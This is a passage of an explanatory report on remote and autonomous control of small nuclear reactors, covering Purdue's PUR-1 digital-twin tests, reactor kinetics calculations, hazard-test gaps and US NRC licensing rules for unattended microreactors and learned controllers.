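(reading − forecast)² / S > 3.84

where S is the variance the software expects in that difference. With this threshold, about 5 percent of healthy readings would set off the alarm. At one check per second, that is 180 false alarms an hour. Purdue's version adds a margin to the threshold and can count alarms over time, which helps to separate a brief change of target from a lasting fault.

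PUR-1 could react to a lost link quite differently from a hot microreactor. Suppose the link fails just after the auxiliary rod has added 10 pcm too much reactivity. A microreactor with feedback of −2 pcm per degree would settle 5 degrees hotter. PUR-1 barely warms up, so feedback would do little at first. The standard equation for the growth of power is

ρ = l/τ + sum of βᵢ / (1 + λᵢτ)

where τ is the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7, and l is the average lifetime of the neutrons that appear at once. The other neutrons emerge late, in six groups, and βᵢ and λᵢ are each group's share and decay rate. With Purdue's values, 10 pcm gives a τ of about 790 seconds, so the power would double roughly every nine minutes until a safety system or an operator intervened. That leaves ample time for an operator at the reactor, but an unattended site would have to rely on the safety system.

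### How well did the models match the reactor?

Purdue also tested its twin over two cycles in which operators took the reactor from zero to 10 percent power, then to 65 percent and back to zero. The operators moved the reactor's own rods while the twin estimated the reactor's state. The twin's power estimates differed from the measured values by 9.2 percent on average, which is about 600 watts at 65 percent of 10 kilowatts. The reactor's digital instruments show power to a fraction of a watt, so a controller making fine corrections would need the live readings as well as the twin.

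Another experiment compared a neural network's estimates with measurements from inside a reactor. Researchers placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of PUR-1's core and measured how radioactive they became, which shows how many neutrons passed through them. A detailed physics simulation differed from these measurements by 6.75 percent on average. The neural network, which Purdue trained on about 2,500 simulations, differed from the simulations by an average of 3.62 percent and from the foil measurements by 17.81 percent.

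The first figure is an average over the whole core, while the second comes from foils at the edge, where the network tends to be less accurate. Even so, the gap between them is a reason for caution about results like NAMAC's, which come only from a simulator, because the error against the plant can be much larger than the error against a simulator.

Purdue has also built decision software that scores forecasts much as NAMAC does. Unlike NAMAC's 2021 version, it rules out any action that would break a safety limit. Chatzidakis lists tests with changing power demand, extra sensor noise and a small false offset. He also notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well such software performs.

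### Which hazards did the tests cover?

| Hazard | SPHERE | MAGNET | PUR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or late messages | Not tried | None reported | Delays measured at Purdue, losses tried on a modelled network |
| Bad sensors | An unsuitable strain gauge recorded | None reported in the twin test | Noise and false offsets tried at Purdue |
| Unfamiliar states | Two heaters at reduced power, with no software response | Forecasts approached a temperature limit | None reported in the remote demonstration |
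| Human takeover | Not tried | None reported | None reported |

Some of the gaps come from using electric heaters. A heater has no chain reaction, so its power does not rise when a control drum turns or fall when the block gets hotter. It also produces no decay heat after it is switched off. Engineers could program the heaters to imitate feedback and decay heat, but the most important part of the test would then rely on simulation. An electrically heated rig also does not expose its sensors to years of neutron damage.

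PUR-1 sustains a real chain reaction but produces very little heat. The decay-heat formula gives about 39 watts one hour after shutdown from a five-hour run at 10 kilowatts. In one five-hour experiment, the water near the top of the pool warmed by about a degree. The reactor therefore cannot reproduce a core that overheats after losing its cooling, or metal that cracks because it cools too fast. Its low power makes it safe for trying a new controller, but tests there can show little about what a bad controller could do to a hot core.

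Replacing the reactor with a simulation allows harsher tests because no core is at risk. The University of New Mexico (2026) ran a learned controller on real industrial control hardware connected to a digital twin of a sodium-cooled microreactor that would produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat. Such a setup can expose delays and faults in the control equipment, but the simulated reactor's response is only as realistic as the model. MARVEL could later provide a real chain reaction in a hot core with liquid-metal coolant, which both approaches lack, though on a very small scale.

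The other gaps are easier to close. The PUR-1 team could cut the link during a power change and record how the auxiliary rod and the reactor respond. It could also run the takeover experiment suggested earlier on a real reactor instead of a simulator. The team would jam the auxiliary rod or freeze the display in Idaho without warning, while a licensed operator at Purdue stood ready to shut the reactor down.

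## What must a developer show US authorities?

A licensed operator had to be at PUR-1's controls even while software in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power. A similar rule applies to power reactors, and it is one of several that would keep a developer from running a microreactor with nobody on site. The NRC, which licenses commercial reactors, spent much of 2026 rewriting these rules.

### The rules in the way in 2018

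*Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control* (Belles and Muhlheim, 2018), a report for Oak Ridge, reviews the NRC's standard licence conditions and identifies six areas that could obstruct a highly autonomous reactor.

| Area | What the rules required | Difficulty for an unattended reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Two senior operators and two operators on site per shift for one running reactor | Nobody is on site |
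| Moving the controls | Only licensed operators may do it, and any other action that could change the power needs the consent of an operator at the controls | Software changes the power by itself |
| Licensed operators | One at the controls at all times, under a senior operator's direction | The control room may be elsewhere |
| Operating limits | Keep the plant within set limits, test the equipment and keep records | Staff on site do the testing |
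| Cybersecurity | Protect digital systems that affect safety, security or emergency response | An off-site control room adds a link to protect |
| Notifications | Report a declared emergency to the NRC within an hour | Software or remote staff must recognise the event |

The staffing rule alone would make a microreactor uneconomic. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 20 workers. At the salary Naranjo de Candido and colleagues assumed, those workers would cost a 2-megawatt reactor about $226 per megawatt-hour. That is nearly twice Idaho's projection for the full cost of electricity from a mass-produced microreactor.

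Emergency staffing would be as hard to provide. The regulation requires only adequate staff, but NRC guidance recommended 10 people on site, 11 more within 30 minutes and another 15 within an hour. At an Arctic site that takes a crew a day to reach, the additional staff would arrive many hours too late.

The rule on controls also affects customers. A factory that draws more steam raises the reactor's power through temperature feedback. Belles and Muhlheim conclude that the factory would need the reactor operator's consent to change its steam demand.

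Belles and Muhlheim thought the most likely route was an exemption from the staffing rule. NuScale, which was developing a small water-cooled reactor, planned to ask for a smaller crew because its design was passively safe and automated, and its operators would have few important tasks and ample time for them. NRC staff proposed to handle such requests individually and rewrite the rule once they had more experience. But NuScale still wanted operators on site, and Belles and Muhlheim expected removing them completely to be harder to justify.

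The other routes did not require an NRC licence. The Department of Energy could authorise research and test reactors, and the president could authorise the military to run power reactors for military purposes.

### The advanced-reactor rule

The NRC's Part 53, an optional set of rules for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

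Part 53 creates a new type of operator for plants that do not rely on people for their core safety functions. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes these operators as "generally licensed". A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not license each operator individually. PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, says the rule also allows smaller crews and remote operation.

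Developers must assess risk with a probabilistic analysis, another systematic method or both, so they could use STPA but don't have to. They must also demonstrate that safety features work, using some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. The NRC says this demonstration must cover how parts of the plant affect each other. A developer could use the demonstration to examine what happens when one faulty controller disturbs several systems at once.

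### The proposed microreactor rule

The NRC's proposed rule, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would add a separate Part 57 to the agency's regulations. The NRC published the proposal on 1 May, and a presidential order set 23 November as the deadline for the final rule. News searches in early December found no final version.

Part 57 would let applicants include remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation in their plans, according to the NRC's summary. The NRC's requirements for operators would depend on whether anyone has to act to keep the radiation dose within a limit, which appears to be 1 rem at the site boundary.

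| | Someone has to act | Nobody has to act |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's name for the plant | Operator-dependent | Operator-independent |
| Operator's licence | Individual | General |
| Medical examination | Required | Not required |
| Training programme | NRC approves it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it |
| Examination programme | NRC approves it and decides who gets a licence | NRC approves it and the employer runs it |

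Either way, the developer would propose a staffing plan and support it with studies of what the operators have to do. Once the NRC approved the plan, changing it would require a licence amendment. The NRC evidently expects some sites to have no staff, because it proposes that unstaffed sites using more highly enriched fuel have it counted at least every six months. Power Magazine reports that one operator might also oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

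Even an operator-independent plant would need an operator. Only licensed people could operate the controls by hand, and the equipment would have to let them start a shutdown immediately. Whether a remote operator could meet this requirement depends largely on what "immediately" means. Oncken and colleagues doubt that present rules would let a remote centre trigger the reactor protection system directly, so the operator might have to start a normal shutdown program instead.

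The proposal would also allow load following, in which the plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, if the developer provides automatic controls, automatic protection or an operator who can intervene at once. This would solve the factory's steam problem. It is less clear how the definition of load following applies to a controller that lowers the power because of a predicted pump failure, since the change isn't a response to an outside signal. A developer would need to settle with the NRC whether an operator has to approve such changes.

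Generally licensed operators could depart from the licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public. The NRC does not expect them to have a safety role, but says it cannot predict every situation. The precaution is sensible, but it means that the last resort in an unforeseen accident could be an operator who has had less NRC scrutiny and little recent practice, and who has several other reactors to watch.

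A reactor may need a person for reasons the dose test does not cover. For example, one that heats a town may need someone to restart it. The test's result also depends on which barriers the developer assumes have failed. Patterson estimates that even MARVEL would produce a dose above 1 rem at 6 kilometres if every barrier failed.

The proposal's summary and its provisions on operators do not call for a hazard analysis of the control system's software. One provision would apply control-room design requirements wherever a credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose over the limit. It omits software errors, an odd gap in a rule meant to allow autonomous operation.

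The NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which argues for lighter regulation of low-consequence reactors, lists the assumptions behind such operation among the points that will determine whether the rule works.

### Updating the software after licensing

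On 1 July, the NRC (2026) proposed a broader overhaul of its licensing rules. The final version is expected in December, according to a summary on an industry forum, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026). The executive summary of the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no changes to the rules on operators, remote operation or autonomous operation, and no requirement for software hazard analysis.

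But the overhaul could affect software updates. Under a rule called 50.59, a plant's owner can make some changes without asking the NRC first if the changes do not increase the likelihood of an accident or malfunction more than minimally. The proposal would let owners use calculated risk figures to show that a change meets this condition.

An owner can use failure records to estimate how likely a new pump is to fail. After retraining a controller, the owner would need to know how likely the new version is to give a dangerous command, but researchers do not yet have a reliable way to calculate this, as the tests of DARE showed. Suppose an owner estimates one dangerous command in 1,000 years for the old version and one in 990 years for the new one, an increase of about 1 percent. If either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the comparison is little evidence that the real increase is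 minimal.

The overhaul would also give owners more freedom to change their safety calculation methods if they have an acceptable programme for testing their models and measuring uncertainty. This could apply to a digital twin used in the safety analysis. Such a programme would be useful for NAMAC's twins, whose simulator scored low on validation.

### How would the NRC judge a hazard analysis?

A developer could submit an STPA even where no rule requires one. The NRC would then have to decide whether the analysis was good enough. In *Hazard Analysis* (Rebstock, 2022), the NRC's own researchers found ample guidance on how to perform a hazard analysis but few published criteria for reviewing one.

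Rebstock, who worked in the NRC's research office, suggests deriving the missing criteria from the guidance on performing the analysis. For instance, if an analyst is supposed to consider late commands, a reviewer can check whether the analysis covers them. Rebstock describes STPA and related methods as becoming dominant for complex digital systems, and argues that hazard analysis may be the only way to get adequate assurance about such systems, but warns that no method guarantees a complete set of questions or correct answers. These are a researcher's conclusions and do not bind the NRC.

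The NRC's 2021 project with Thomas tested whether its staff could learn STPA. Fifty-nine people attended some of the seminars and workshops, and participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and much of the evidence is the participants' own opinion. The project is therefore stronger evidence that regulators can learn STPA than of how reliably they would judge someone else's analysis.

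The participants themselves listed what they lacked:

- experience of using STPA on a real safety system
- guidance for reviewing an analysis
- guidance for companies preparing one
- criteria for judging whether an analyst is competent.

The participants worried most about cases where a safety system's redundant parts share one design, and so could fail together, and the developer mainly argues that STPA has found every significant hazard. They suggested the NRC's licensing of reactor operators as a model for qualifying analysts.

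Searches found no current NRC statement that permits or forbids a learned AI model to control a reactor, though one may exist. The NRC's proposed conditions for load following refer to automated control systems without distinguishing learned controllers from hand-written ones. Before choosing a controller that nobody can check line by line, a developer should therefore ask the NRC what evidence it would accept.

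### The Department of Energy route

In 2018, Belles and Muhlheim wrote that a reactor at a Department of Energy site still needed an NRC licence if its purpose was to supply energy or demonstrate a commercial design. By 2026 the department was authorising demonstration reactors for Antares and other companies that hope to sell their reactors. These authorisations let a company start a test reactor without first getting a commercial NRC licence.

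The developer submits a safety analysis to the Department of Energy, which can approve it in stages, as it has begun to do for the MARVEL microreactor. Belles and Muhlheim expected the department's review of an autonomous test reactor to raise much the same issues as an NRC review. A developer seeking approval from the department instead of the NRC still has to explain what replaces the operator.

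A company that wants to sell power commercially then applies to the NRC. A final rule announced on 22 October lets it reuse analyses and test data from Department of Energy or military demonstration projects. The rule was due to take effect in late November. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The text of the rule also lists changes in how the design functions and in its safety assumptions among the differences to identify.

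The NRC has also issued voluntary guidance, effective 23 November, that matches its requirements in some basic areas to the earlier DOE or DOW authorisations (Headwaters Wire, *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized*, 2026).

The presidential order behind the October rule directs the NRC to review only risks from a reactor's new use, not those the earlier review addressed. For an autonomous reactor, it therefore matters whether removing the staff counts as a new risk. The applicant clearly has to show what replaces the operator if the test reactor's safety analysis relied on one to order a scram. But if the analysis didn't rely on any staff, the applicant might argue that nothing has changed, even if staff corrected small errors throughout the test.

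### From a staffed test to an unattended reactor

Some evidence from a staffed test applies well to unstaffed operation. Temperature feedback and heat loss through the vessel wall work the same way with or without operators. A test can also show how quickly thermometers drift or motors wear out. But the reactor has to run hot, so tests at almost no power, like the start-up of Antares's Mark-0, can't provide this evidence.

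Evidence about the controller is harder to transfer to an unattended site, because operators can make the controller look better than it is. Suppose the software lets the core get too hot four times in a year, and each time an operator lowers the power before the protection system reacts, so the plant records no scrams that year. At an unattended site, the same software might have caused four scrams, or four long periods of overheating just below the trip limit.

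A developer can correct for this by recording every intervention and simulating what would have happened without it. A better option is for the operators to agree in advance to step in only when a reading passes a set limit. The test would then show how the controller recovers from its mistakes, while the operators could still stop it.

A short test also says little about rare errors. If errors occur at random and none occurs in n reactor-years, the most that engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence is

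error rate < 3/n per year

If five reactors each run for a year without a dangerous controller error, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/5, or 0.6 errors per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 could still have 60 errors a year. To show that the rate is below one error per 100 reactor-years, the developer would need 300 reactor-years without an error, all with the same software. Retraining the controller could restart the count.

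This is why developers prefer to base the safety case on physics and the protection system, and to class the controller as non-safety equipment.

### What does the non-safety label avoid?

Safety equipment must meet strict rules on quality assurance, independence and design. One standard in the NRC's regulations requires designers to document the conditions that could interfere with a safety function and what will preserve the function in them. Such standards would be hard for a learned controller to meet, because nobody can trace each of its decisions to a written requirement. Classifying the controller as non-safety avoids most of the review against these rules.

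Belles and Muhlheim expect highly autonomous controllers to connect directly to safety systems, which would bring the controllers under the cybersecurity rules. Safety analysts also usually treat a control fault as an event that could start an accident, as Patterson did with MARVEL's control drums.

Analysts often consider one fault at a time, but a faulty controller could cause several at once. It could also put the reactor in a condition outside the safety analysis's assumptions, for example by breaking MARVEL's start-up rule for the drums. The protection system would still work as designed, but the accident might be worse than any that analysts had considered.

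A poor controller can also trigger the protection system too often. Suppose, for illustration, that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. With one demand every two years, it would fail about once every 20,000 years. If a faulty controller caused 20 demands a year, the same protection system would fail about once every 500 years.

A safety review that concentrates on large accidents may also miss slow damage from frequent power changes, because it may not cover how the controller behaves during normal operation.

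Part 57 could widen these gaps. Applicants could propose their own definition of "safety-related". Power Magazine also reports that they could analyse one worst-case accident instead of many separate events. This shortcut is sound if that accident is worse than anything the controller could cause, but establishing that requires a hazard analysis of the controller.

There are still good reasons to label the controller non-safety. If it were safety equipment, the reactor's safety would depend on the least understood software in the plant. Keeping it out of the safety case forces the developer to provide protection that works without it, and that protection can be simple enough to test thoroughly. The non-safety label also lets engineers fix the controller quickly. Where even an unrealistically severe accident would give the public a very small dose, a full safety review of the controller would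 be expensive and protect few people.

The label is reasonable if the developer assumes in the safety analysis that the controller can give any combination of commands at the worst moment, as Sandia did with its all-powerful intruder. If the reactor still stays within its limits, the NRC does not have to judge the neural network. The developer would still need to prevent slow damage, for example with a separate device that the controller cannot override and that limits how often and how fast the power can change.
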